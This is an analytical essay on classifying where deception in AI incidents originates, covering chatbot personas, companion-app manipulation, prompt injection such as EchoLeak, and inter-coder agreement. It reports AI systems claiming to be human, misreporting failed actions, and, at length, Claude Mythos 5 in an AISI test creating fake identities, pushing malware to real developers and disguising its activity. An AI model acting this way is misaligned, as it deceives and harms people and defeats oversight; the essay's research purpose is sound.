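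A persona prompt can be an instruction to deceive. If a company running a medical advice line tells its model to pose as a surgeon with 25 years' experience and hides the pretence from patients, the company has decided to deceive them and the code is "human". The same prompt in an openly fictional game doesn't deceive anyone who understands the game. The "design" code suits cases between these, where a company offers a humanlike persona for a purpose other than deception, such as engagement, and users take the persona literally.

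### Feelings and memories

A chatbot can mislead people about its nature without claiming to be human, such as by saying it is lonely or recalling a childhood. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It coded 21.2% of the chatbot messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. These messages were much more common in longer conversations.

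Because the team chose people who had come to harm, the percentage does not describe ordinary use. Users may also have encouraged some of the claims. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. That user did not set out to deceive anyone, but a coder could hardly attribute everything that followed to the product's design. Coders can avoid the question of machine consciousness by relying on claims that are easier to disprove, such as those about Billie's apartment rather than Billie's feelings.

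Models also make humanlike claims when no product is built around them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, since replaced by newer ones, with 660 prompts written to elicit "dark patterns". The term comes from web design and means features that manipulate users against their intentions, often for profit. Three language models judged the replies, and on average 48% showed the pattern the prompt was meant to elicit. Among replies to the prompts for each pattern, 35% presented the chatbot as a person or other entity, and 77% tried to build a sense of friendship.

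Despite its name, the benchmark mostly provides evidence about models. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, and the benchmark included no profile pictures or check marks. Their statement that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products therefore goes beyond the results, which show the favouritism but not what caused it. Two of the six categories also fit deception by design poorly. "Harmful generation" includes writing misinformation on request, where the user may be the deceiver, and "sneaking" means changing the meaning of a text in a summary or rewrite, which could be a mistake.

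Kran and colleagues also found that models from the same company had similar overall rates, and suggest that these may reflect the company's values and policies. But there are large differences within these averages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo presented itself as a person or other entity in 66% of the relevant replies, while GPT-4 did so in only 13%, so a coder should not assume that a company's next model will behave like its last one.

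### Goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two coders classified them.

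The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31% of all 1,200 replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one. The last column below applies the functional definition of deception and is not part of the study.

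| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages the person then sent | False belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | None |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | None by itself |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | That it has needs |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | None by itself |
| Hint of something still to tell | 16% | 3.60 | Only if there is nothing to tell |
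| Physical restraint, in words | 13% | 1.59 | Unlikely, since it reads as role play |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Most of this is manipulation that creates no obvious false belief, so a coder should not count every such reply as deception. Pleas that imply emotional need are the clearest candidates for deception, and they made up about 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. They were among the least effective at keeping people in the chat. Hints that there was more to tell worked best, mainly by making people curious.

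De Freitas and colleagues take the zero for Flourish to show that design produces these replies, since Flourish was built for wellness and did not sell premium extras. The result is suggestive, but the apps may also use different models, and on three of them the team talked to popular characters, some of which users may have written. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they look like default behaviour rather than the product of a long relationship. Running the same app with a second model would be a much better test.

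### Status messages, disclosure and marketing

A false status message may originate in the product's design or in the model. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a case in which an agent tells the user that it sent an email although the email tool returned an error. Its annotators label the failed action and the later report separately, which is also useful in incident coding because only the report can deceive. An agent that writes such a report is a candidate for the model code. The design code fits if the surrounding software displays "Sent" whenever the user clicks the button, since any model would then appear to have sent the email. That display may be only a bug, however, so the coder still has to find a goal that the false message served, such as making an unreliable service look dependable.

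Incidents are harder to classify when a product passes work between several agents. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without checking them. A more careful model might check them, but no model could if the product gave the main agent no access to the underlying records. In that case, the design is the more plausible origin of the deception.

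A buried notice is harder to spot than a missing one because coders can easily mistake it for adequate disclosure. Horwitz reports that New York requires chatbots to disclose, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not people. Wongbandue's chat opened with a notice. Coders should therefore record where the notice appeared, how long it stayed visible and whether anything nearby contradicted it, as Billie's check mark did.

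Marketing is the easiest of these mechanisms to document, because companies publish it. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, summarised in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, alleges that the company presented its service as safe and appropriate for minors and failed to disclose that chatbots could assure children they were real. A coder can check such an allegation against a saved copy of the advertisement or product page from the time of the incident. Replacing the model would not change the advertisement, though a false claim in it could become true if the new model behaved differently.

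### Evidence that rarely reaches the news

The best evidence for coding a deception as part of the design would be a document showing what the company built or permitted, such as a system prompt, an internal guideline or a design specification. It would be nearly as good to find that users still formed the same false belief after the model was changed. Reports from many unconnected users are weaker evidence than they might seem, because those users usually share a model as well as an interface.

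Persistence over time needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Billie still claimed to be real four months after Wongbandue died, but Horwitz does not report whether Meta had changed the model by then. The greeting is a better clue. Meta launched an earlier Billie in 2023 with the likeness of the television personality Kendall Jenner, then deleted it. The later version had a different picture but began conversations with exactly the same words, so at least part of the persona was a fixed script.

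Horwitz had the transcript from the family, the standards, interviews with current and former employees, and new test conversations, whereas most stories about a chatbot have only a screenshot and a company statement. Li and colleagues suspect that databases underreport problems in design and development partly because companies have no incentive or obligation to publicise them. The databases they used also focus on single events, which suits a fatal fall better than a misleading persona that thousands of people use for months.

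Many users also never realise that anything happened, so they do not complain to a newspaper about it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of manipulative moves. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative ones. They noticed suggestions of human feelings or experience most often, but flagged only 14% of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the agent failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

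A coder can sometimes fill the gap by testing the product, as Pennsylvania's investigator did. Asking a neutral question from a fresh account and saving the transcript takes little time, and it shows whether the behaviour depends on what the original user wrote. A later test cannot prove what the product did on the day of the incident, so coders should record it as supporting evidence, with the date of the test.

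### From a misleading persona to "overreliance"

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists Wongbandue's death as *Incident 1180* (2025). The automatic labels are "AI" for Entity, "unintentional" for Intent, and 5.1 ("overreliance and unsafe use") for the MIT subdomain. The editors mention neither the check mark nor Meta's standards in their description, so a coder who did not open the Reuters article would have almost nothing to support a design code.

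The AI Incident Database defines 5.1 as "Anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems by users", which describes only what users do. The definition also mentions malicious actors who exploit trust, but not companies that encourage it. Under this label, Wongbandue is recorded as an elderly man who relied too much on a chatbot, and the record omits that Meta gave the chatbot, Billie, a verification badge. The wording also suggests teaching users to be more careful, though Wongbandue did ask several times whether Billie was real.

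Changing the Entity label to "Human" would not fix this, because that value covers both malicious design and improper use. It would group the company that built a misleading persona with a customer who misused a product.

The OECD monitor has no field for design either, and its automated explanations describe the same death in different ways. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) attributes the harm to "misuse" in its explanation for one newspaper's story and to a system that "malfunctioned" in its explanation for another's. Wongbandue was the only person using the chatbot, and nothing in Meta's standards suggests that it malfunctioned. The explanation for a *Bangkok Post* article mentions the check mark and the small AI label, so some of the coverage included the relevant facts.

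Li and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers. The closest match to deception by design in their count is the nine release-related failures, in which a developer did not explain a system's capabilities and limitations in terms that users understand, or did not anticipate a plausible use. But this low number is weak evidence of how common misleading products are, because the scheme has no code for a deceptive persona or interface. Coders may well have classified such cases as hallucinations or as failures to meet users' expectations.

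### Does design need its own code?

The main argument against a third category is that people make every interface. Someone at Meta chose Billie's picture, wrote the greeting and approved the standards. Those standards were detailed enough to permit a chatbot to recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, so not addressing claims to be human looks like a choice. In Tech Policy Press, the researcher Livia Garofalo argues that, given those rules, the outcome was "essentially, predicted". On this view, deception by design is human deception, and labelling it "design" leaves out the people responsible and might even help a company avoid blame.

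The same argument would also apply to deception coded as model-originated, though, because people choose the training data and rewards that lead an agent to report unfinished work as finished. If any earlier human choice made a deception human-originated, nearly every incident would get the same code and the field would be useless.

In practice, a two-way scheme would obscure who can fix the problem. It would code both Billie and the voice-clone fraudster as "human", even though Meta can change Billie's persona and notices and no company has that kind of control over a fraudster. After Reuters asked about its standards, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic chats with children. Diep's added sentence is another fix for operators to make, since ordinary users cannot edit the system prompt.

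A compromise would keep the human and model codes and add a field for the person's role, such as user, deployer or developer. This would preserve the distinction between operators and users and address the worry about blame. But a coder would still need evidence that someone at the company had decided to deceive before using the human code. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that manipulative patterns can come from deliberate optimisation for engagement, or from training and prompting with no such aim. Suppose a company tries ten greetings and keeps the one that holds users longest. It may end up with a misleading greeting even though nobody meant to mislead users. With only two codes, a coder would mark that case "unclear" or blame the model.

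The design code is useful mainly where a product creates a false belief that benefits its operator, but the evidence does not show that anyone decided to mislead. If documents show that someone adopted a feature to deceive, the incident should be coded "human", with the company recorded as the deceiver.

Platforms like Character.AI complicate the division between operators and users, because one user writes a character that thousands of others talk to. If Emilie's creator had written the profile to sell fake prescriptions, the deception would be human-originated. If the creator only wanted a psychiatrist for a story, and a distressed stranger later found the character by searching for "psychiatry", the design code fits better. The creator could still delete the profile, but only the platform can decide whether searches for psychiatric help should return fictional doctors.

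## Assigning a code when several causes are present

A user, a model and a platform all contributed to the creation of Emilie, the fictional psychiatrist. A coder who can recognise each origin still needs a rule for choosing among them.

The six-step procedure below combines rules from published schemes with the three counterfactual questions. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the unit of counting and merge duplicate reports.
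2. Name who held which false belief.
3. Lay out the chain of actions that led to the belief.
4. Ask the three counterfactual questions.
5. Grade the evidence for the origin.
6. Record one origin and any contributing causes, or "undetermined" if the reports leave the origin unclear.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The closest published precedent is a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Each record has exactly one of four causal roles:

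| Causal role | Meaning | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The agent took the consequential action | 380 | 78% |
| AI as target | The AI system was the target | 69 | 14% |
| Human acted on output | A person acted on what the system produced | 36 | 7% |
| Elicitation only | Someone only drew a response out of the system | 2 | 0.4% |

These roles describe who acted, which can differ from who decided to deceive. If an attacker's email tricks an assistant into leaking files, the assistant is the actor even though the attacker originates the deception. The registry also excludes deepfakes, which make up a large share of human-originated deception, so the 78% doesn't measure how often models originate deception.

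Besides the role, a record can have any number of codes from a list of ten security risks for agents published by the security organisation OWASP. Two of the ten mention deception, and both would group deception that humans originated with deception that models originated. "Human-agent trust exploitation" covers cases where people rely on deceptive or merely incorrect output. "Rogue agents" covers agents that deceive outside their authorised scope, including agents that an adversary operates.

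The registry's structure is more useful here than its categories. Each record has one exclusive role, can have several mechanism codes, and must include a supporting quotation. The registry also flags the 113 records in which the role is debatable. Kumar and colleagues count 315 uncontested records among the 380 in which the agent acted, which leaves 65 contested (17%). Of the 107 records with other roles, 48 are contested (45%). Curators seem to have been less sure of the role when they decided that the agent was not the one acting.

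### Fixing the unit

For a study of where deceptions start, incidents are a better unit to count than reports. If a coder counts reports, a story that fifty newspapers cover will count fifty times, and the totals will mostly measure press attention. Counting reports is faster, though, and it keeps each piece of evidence separate.

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records, then merged 115 of them (19%) as duplicates. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources and quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. They also recorded which candidates went into each merged record, so that anyone can undo a bad merge. Coders of deception should do the same, because two reports of one incident may disagree about who was responsible.

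Coders can also merge too much. The registry gives a campaign one record however many victims it has. A disclosed security flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm. A similar rule for deception would split an incident whenever its parts could have different origins. Suppose a lawyer files invented citations in good faith, then falsely tells the judge that a colleague checked them. The filing is an error and the statement is human-originated deception, so a single code would misdescribe one of them.

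A coder could count 19 incidents, 10 or one in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI regards the actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly a single sustained effort by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but two of the actions came from a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the splitting rule, Mythos 5's effort is one incident and the GPT-5.6 Sol run is another, because evidence about one model's behaviour may not apply to the other.

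### Who believed what

The coder next writes the false belief as a sentence with the person who held it as the subject, such as "The programmer believed that the agent had updated all 15 files." If the reports don't support any such sentence, the coder should not assign an origin. Doing this before looking at causes keeps dramatic incidents without deception, such as an erased hard drive, out of the dataset.

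Some incidents involve several false beliefs. Wongbandue believed that Big sis Billie was a real woman and that she lived at a particular New York address. The product's picture and check mark supported the first belief, while the model supplied the address. Recording only the main belief is quicker, but listing them all helps the coder see where origins might differ. The incident's code should follow the belief the others depend on, which here is that Billie was real, because the address mattered to Wongbandue only if she was.

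If the target sees through a lie, nobody holds a false belief, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude the case. Whether the case was recorded would then depend on the target's alertness, which has nothing to do with where the lie came from. It is better to record what the deceiver tried to make someone believe, with a separate field for whether the attempt worked. Kumar and colleagues similarly distinguish harm that a real party suffered from harm that someone only demonstrated was possible.

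It is harder to decide whether software can be deceived. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email acts as though they came from its user. Under the functional definition, a bird can be deceived by a fly that looks like a wasp, and the assistant's case is not very different. People who think that only humans hold beliefs would exclude it, or would look for a person who was misled. The simplest solution is to include such cases and enter "system" as the deceived party, so that analysts who want only human victims can remove them.

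### How far back to go

The coder then lists the actions that led to the belief, in order, with the person or system responsible for each. For the email attack, the chain might be:

1. A company connects an assistant to its employees' email.
2. An attacker sends an employee a message containing instructions for the assistant.
3. The assistant reads the message and follows the instructions.
4. Private data leaves the company.

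The nearest cause of the leak is the assistant. Choosing the nearest cause is practical because reports usually describe the last action best and coders would probably agree on it. Li and colleagues asked their coders about the most immediate source of harm. Similarly, when a system fetches something without a human choice in between, Kumar and colleagues count it as the agent's action. But for deception, the nearest cause is often just the tool, so a coder following this rule would attribute the phone fraud to the voice-cloning software.

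Coding the first cause instead can identify people who could have prevented the harm, such as whoever connected the assistant to the email system. But there is no obvious place to stop, because someone also trained the model and chose the training data, so every incident eventually leads back to a developer.

A workable compromise is to choose the earliest link in the causal chain that served a goal by supplying the falsehood or the decision to use one. In the email attack, that link is the attacker's message. Connecting the assistant to the email system came earlier and made the attack possible, but it supplied nothing false.

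By the same rule, the earlier instruction for a chatbot to call an unsafe battery safe supplies the falsehood, but the instruction to keep customers from cancelling does not. Training that rewards finished work is also too general to count as supplying a particular false report, unlike training a model to lie when a trigger appears.

The origin may change over time. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot has been inventing a cancellation fee, finds that this reduces cancellations, and deliberately leaves the chatbot running. Incidents before that decision would be model-originated, and later ones would be human-originated because someone has chosen to use the falsehood. This is a judgement call, and a coder would need a dated document as evidence of the decision, since a company that is slow to fix a fault has not necessarily chosen to keep it.

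### Asking all three questions

The three counterfactual questions (about another tool, another honest user and another model behind the same interface) now apply to a specific belief and chain.

Stopping at the first yes saves time and would be fine for most deepfake scams, but it makes the result depend on the order of the questions. In the email attack, all three answers may be yes: the attacker could have tried an ordinary phishing message, the assistant would probably have obeyed the same email in another user's inbox, and a different model with the same access might have obeyed it too.

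The coder uses the chain to decide which answer gives the origin. The attacker supplied the false instructions, so the origin is human. The other answers are still useful because they identify contributing causes: the model can't tell an email from a command, and the product gives it private data along with messages from strangers. If all three answers are no, the coder has probably missed someone in the chain, or the incident was an error rather than deception.

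Most of these answers are informed guesses, because investigators rarely rerun the incident. When they rerun it with a different model or instructions, the results should outweigh the coder's intuition.

### Grading the evidence

Kumar and colleagues admit a record only if they can open a supporting page and copy a sentence from it that establishes the event. They held back 52 leads that failed this test. They rate 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. They also caution that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim.

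Good sourcing does not settle the causal role, however. At most 30 of the 113 contested records can be medium-confidence, so at least 83 contested records have high confidence. A vendor's own report may leave no doubt that an incident happened and still not establish who was responsible. Coders of deception therefore need a separate grade for the origin, with a quotation to support it:

- **High:** a prompt, transcript, log, internal document or court finding shows where the falsehood came from, or repeated trials do.
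- **Medium:** no such record is public, but the reported facts make the other origins unlikely.
- **Low:** one origin is only slightly more plausible than another.

The Bengaluru investment scam, which unknown people clearly planned, would be medium.

For low-grade cases, "undetermined" is a better default code for the origin than the coder's best guess. Once someone adds up the codes, a guess looks the same as a finding, and a named company or person may get the blame. The drawback is that this default discards the information in the guess, and a dataset full of "undetermined" is not much use.

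Coders should use "undetermined" when the evidence is too thin to choose an origin. If two origins each have real evidence, coders should record the one with stronger evidence and flag the case as contested, as Kumar and colleagues do. Analysts can then check how much their results depend on the disputed cases.

The sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records do not establish how any safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues code missing information as unknown instead of assuming that there were no safeguards. Likewise, a news story that never mentions a system prompt is not evidence that the prompt was harmless.

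### One origin, several contributing causes

There is a good argument for allowing several origins. Incidents have several causes, and forcing a choice can make a case look simpler than it was. Li and colleagues lost little by allowing several failure modes per incident.

If an incident can have several origins, a human-originated fraud that used a chatbot could appear under both "human" and "model", which is the confusion the new field is supposed to remove. Assigning a single origin also makes the totals add up to the number of incidents. Kumar and colleagues get most of the benefits of both single and multiple codes. Each of their records has one causal role, but the 451 records within OWASP's scope have 964 mechanism codes, an average of 2.14 each. Coders of deception can likewise assign one origin and as many contributing causes as the evidence supports.

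When two parties seem to deceive together, the coder can code their falsehoods separately if they have different origins. For example, a seller might tell a chatbot to exaggerate a scooter's range, and the chatbot might also invent a safety certificate. If the falsehoods are too entangled to separate, the coder should base the code on the earliest link in the causal chain and flag the case as contested.

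A contributing cause made the deception more likely to happen or succeed but did not supply the falsehood. Examples include missing safeguards, excessive permissions, a confusing interface and a task with no honest solution. Recording these causes is useful because they may be easier to fix than the origin. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on several recent tests that affected the outside world. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin says. A laboratory can add monitoring without first deciding whether a person or a model originated any deception that followed.

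### Five cases

The table applies the procedure to five cases. The codes are illustrative, and the last column gives one new fact per case that would change its code.

| Case | Code | Reason | Contributing causes | Fact that would change the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files fabricated citations in court | Error, no deception | The tool invented the cases and the lawyer believed them | The lawyer did not check | The lawyer knew before filing that the cases did not exist: human |
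| An agent publicly shames a Matplotlib maintainer | Undetermined | The post was hostile, but the reports do not establish what false belief it caused | Unknown | Readers believed a false claim that the agent had added unprompted: model |
| Grok invents review queues for Grokipedia edits | Model, medium, contested | Grok repeatedly described a process that did not exist, which made requests look handled | Unknown | The company had told Grok to say that the queues existed: human |
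| A third party's hidden text deceives an agent | Human, high | The sender wrote the false instructions | The model obeyed text in an email; the product gave it private data | Another agent wrote the text without being asked to: model |
| Claude Mythos 5 makes fake accounts during AISI's test | Model, high, in a test | Nobody had told it to deceive the maintainer | Faulty task instructions, open internet access, disabled safeguards, no live monitoring | The task prompt told it to impersonate outside developers: human |

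In the court filing, the lawyer is the nearest cause and the tool is the first, and coding by either can mislead because, on the usual facts, neither used a falsehood to serve a goal. In the registry's terms, a human acted on the output whether or not the lawyer knew that the citations were fake, but the origin code depends on what the lawyer knew. A log could also be evidence that the model originated the deception, if it showed that the tool had searched a legal database, found nothing, and told the lawyer that it had verified the cases. That statement would resemble the coding agent's false progress report.

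The Matplotlib case is the hardest of the five to code, even though Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave it a high score. Public shaming can consist of true statements, opinions or insults, so a coder has to find a specific false claim and some sign that the agent was trying to make readers believe it.

The agent's owner later published its system prompt. This can show whether the owner had given the agent standing orders to attack people or had only encouraged a combative style, which would be a contributing cause. But a separate request for this particular post would not appear in the system prompt, and an owner who publishes a prompt after a scandal has an interest in how it looks. A complete activity log would be better evidence. If the log showed that the owner had asked for false accusations, the code would be "human".

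Grok's invented review queues are easier to code because the false belief is clear. Users thought their proposed edits were waiting for review. Grok kept inventing the queues for months, which looks more like a pattern than a single mistake. The case is contested because Grok may have had no information about how Grokipedia handles edits, so the queues could be an error. If Grok could see that it had no tool for submitting edits, the case for the model code would be much stronger. If the company had instructed Grok to reassure users about a queue that did not exist, the company would have supplied the falsehood.

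Kumar and colleagues give a real example of injected text, called EchoLeak. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. The registry lists EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realised because no customer suffered documented harm. The causal role would presumably be "agent acted", under the rule about actions without a human choice in between, but the origin is human because people wrote the email. A coder should also mark the case as a demonstration, so that nobody counts the researchers as criminals.

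Injected instructions can originate with a model as well as a human. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. A coder who treated every injected instruction as human-originated would miscode this incident.

### The fake accounts in AISI's test

The Mythos 5 case has better evidence than almost any other agent incident because AISI and Anthropic both had the transcripts and tried to reproduce the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. The task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After permitted methods failed, the model noticed that a test machine contacted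 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to plant malware there for the machine to download. The project it chose belonged to developers unconnected to the test.

Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted the malicious code and emailed the maintainers as if it were a human user. After running other code that the model had uploaded, an outside developer warned the maintainers. The model then created a second identity to vouch for the change. AISI adds that the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." A maintainer refused the code, so the main deception failed. The intended false beliefs were that the code was safe and that an independent person had endorsed it.

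The best argument for a human code is that AISI created the conditions for the deception. It set a hacking task, left internet access open, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous behaviour, and did not tell the agent to avoid social engineering. The faulty instructions also made deception almost the only way to succeed.

But AISI reports that the agent was "never instructed to deceive", and that agents sometimes took unsanctioned action even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. The other models' runs are also evidence against blaming the set-up alone. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the remaining five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. The comparison is rough, since AISI used two versions of the challenge and the faulty instructions affected only some runs.

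In a later, more systematic comparison, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and the other five models in 7% or less. These figures measure attacks, which need not involve lying to a person. Some newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment, so their low rates may exaggerate how much better they would behave elsewhere. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

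Another experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues is some evidence that the circumstances contributed. They took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, changed details, and had various models continue from there. Every model they reported results for, except Opus 5.5, sometimes continued the attack. This suggests that a half-finished attack in the record makes further wrongdoing more likely. The experiment doesn't test whether these models would have thought of the attack themselves, because they inherited a plan that was already under way.

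During the attack, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated person in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, its fake accounts might be comparable to lies told in a game. But Järviniemi and colleagues found the model's reasons poor. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue the attack, which the team interprets as motivated reasoning.

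They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and the internet connection was live. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. But when left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit limit in the original instructions might therefore have prevented the incident, so it is reasonable to record its absence as a contributing cause.

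Anthropic's replays can be reconciled with this if a warning works mainly before the model has committed to a plan. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the transcript, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Later in the attack, similar information made little difference. The model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum".

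The coder can classify the deception as model-originated without deciding what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer. The model created the second identity itself, so it had access to the information that no independent person had endorsed the code. The endorsement served the model's goal of finishing the task, and the model kept up the pretence after a warning. Those facts meet the test for model-originated deception. If the model sincerely took the maintainer for a simulation, that would affect how much intent to attribute to it, but the false endorsement would still have come from the model.

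The disabled safeguards belong among the contributing causes for a similar reason. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Turning such filters off made the deception easier to carry out but did not supply a fake identity or a reason to create one.

AISI had an interest in playing down its own configuration and Anthropic had an interest in playing it up, so their agreement on the main events supports a high grade. The repeated trials support it too. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. If the review found that the task prompt told the agent to pose as other developers, the code would have to change to "human", no matter how often the model had behaved the same way in later simulations.

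## Testing whether coders agree

Two people could follow the same six steps for Grok's invented review queues and choose different codes, one "model" and the other "error". If that happened often, a count of model-originated deceptions would depend on who did the coding. The usual check is for two people to code the same incidents separately and compare their answers. No published study appears to have done this for the origin of deception across a public database, although researchers have tested agreement on related questions, such as how severe a harm was.

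### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of incidents to which both coders give the same code. It can be misleading when one code is much more common than the others. For example, if nearly all the incidents in a sample are deepfake scams, where a human originated the deception, two coders who enter "human" every time without reading the reports will agree completely.

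Cohen's kappa, usually just called kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned codes at random, using each code as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

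Suppose two coders classify 100 deceptions as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Second coder: human | Second coder: model | Second coder: design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: human | 70 | 6 | 3 | 79 |
| First coder: model | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| First coder: design | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 77 | 15 | 8 | 100 |

The coders agree on 70 + 8 + 4 = 82 incidents, or 82%. To get the expected agreement, multiply the two coders' shares for each code and add the results:

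(0.79 × 0.77) + (0.13 × 0.15) + (0.08 × 0.08) ≈ 0.634

Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634), or about 0.51. On a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, this is "moderate" agreement (0.41–0.60), one band below "substantial" (0.61–0.80). The bands are only conventions, but 82% agreement is clearly less impressive once chance is accounted for. If the first coder had written "human" for all 100 incidents, the two would still have agreed on 77, and kappa would have been 0.

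Neither figure shows which codes the coders disagreed on. To find out, a researcher can calculate agreement separately for each code, which is twice the number of incidents to which both coders gave the code, divided by the total number of times the two coders used it. Agreement is 57% (16/28) for the model code, 90% for the human code and 50% for the design code. A study of the 13 incidents that the first coder attributed to models would include five that the second coder attributed to something else.

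Kappa also depends on the mix of incidents. If the three codes were equally common, expected agreement would be about 33%, and the same 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.73. A high kappa from a balanced sample therefore doesn't guarantee a high one in a database made up mostly of scams.

Weighted kappa is for codes with a natural order, such as severity ratings. It gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size, then compares the total penalty with the one expected by chance:

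weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / expected penalty)

The common quadratic version of weighted kappa squares the distance between two coders' ratings, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Origins have no order ("model" is not halfway between "human" and "design"), so ordinary kappa suits them better.

### The MIT pilot

The only published test of coders on the MIT tracker's causal fields is a pilot that the MIT AI Risk Repository reported in June 2026. The team chose ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven MIT risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately. They used the same instructions as the tracker's language model and were told to ignore anything they already knew about the incidents.

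The reviewers rated the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the three MIT causal fields, and the MIT domain and subdomain. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. According to the repository, differences in experience, incomplete reports and the amount of judgement involved may all have contributed to the disagreements. The reviewers then discussed their answers and agreed on a label for each rating.

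Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using, and seven possible replacements rated the same incidents. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. Several models matched or exceeded the two people's level of agreement on harm severity, domain and the causal taxonomy. On subdomain, some fell short by about ten percentage points, or one incident in the sample of ten. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were the strongest overall.

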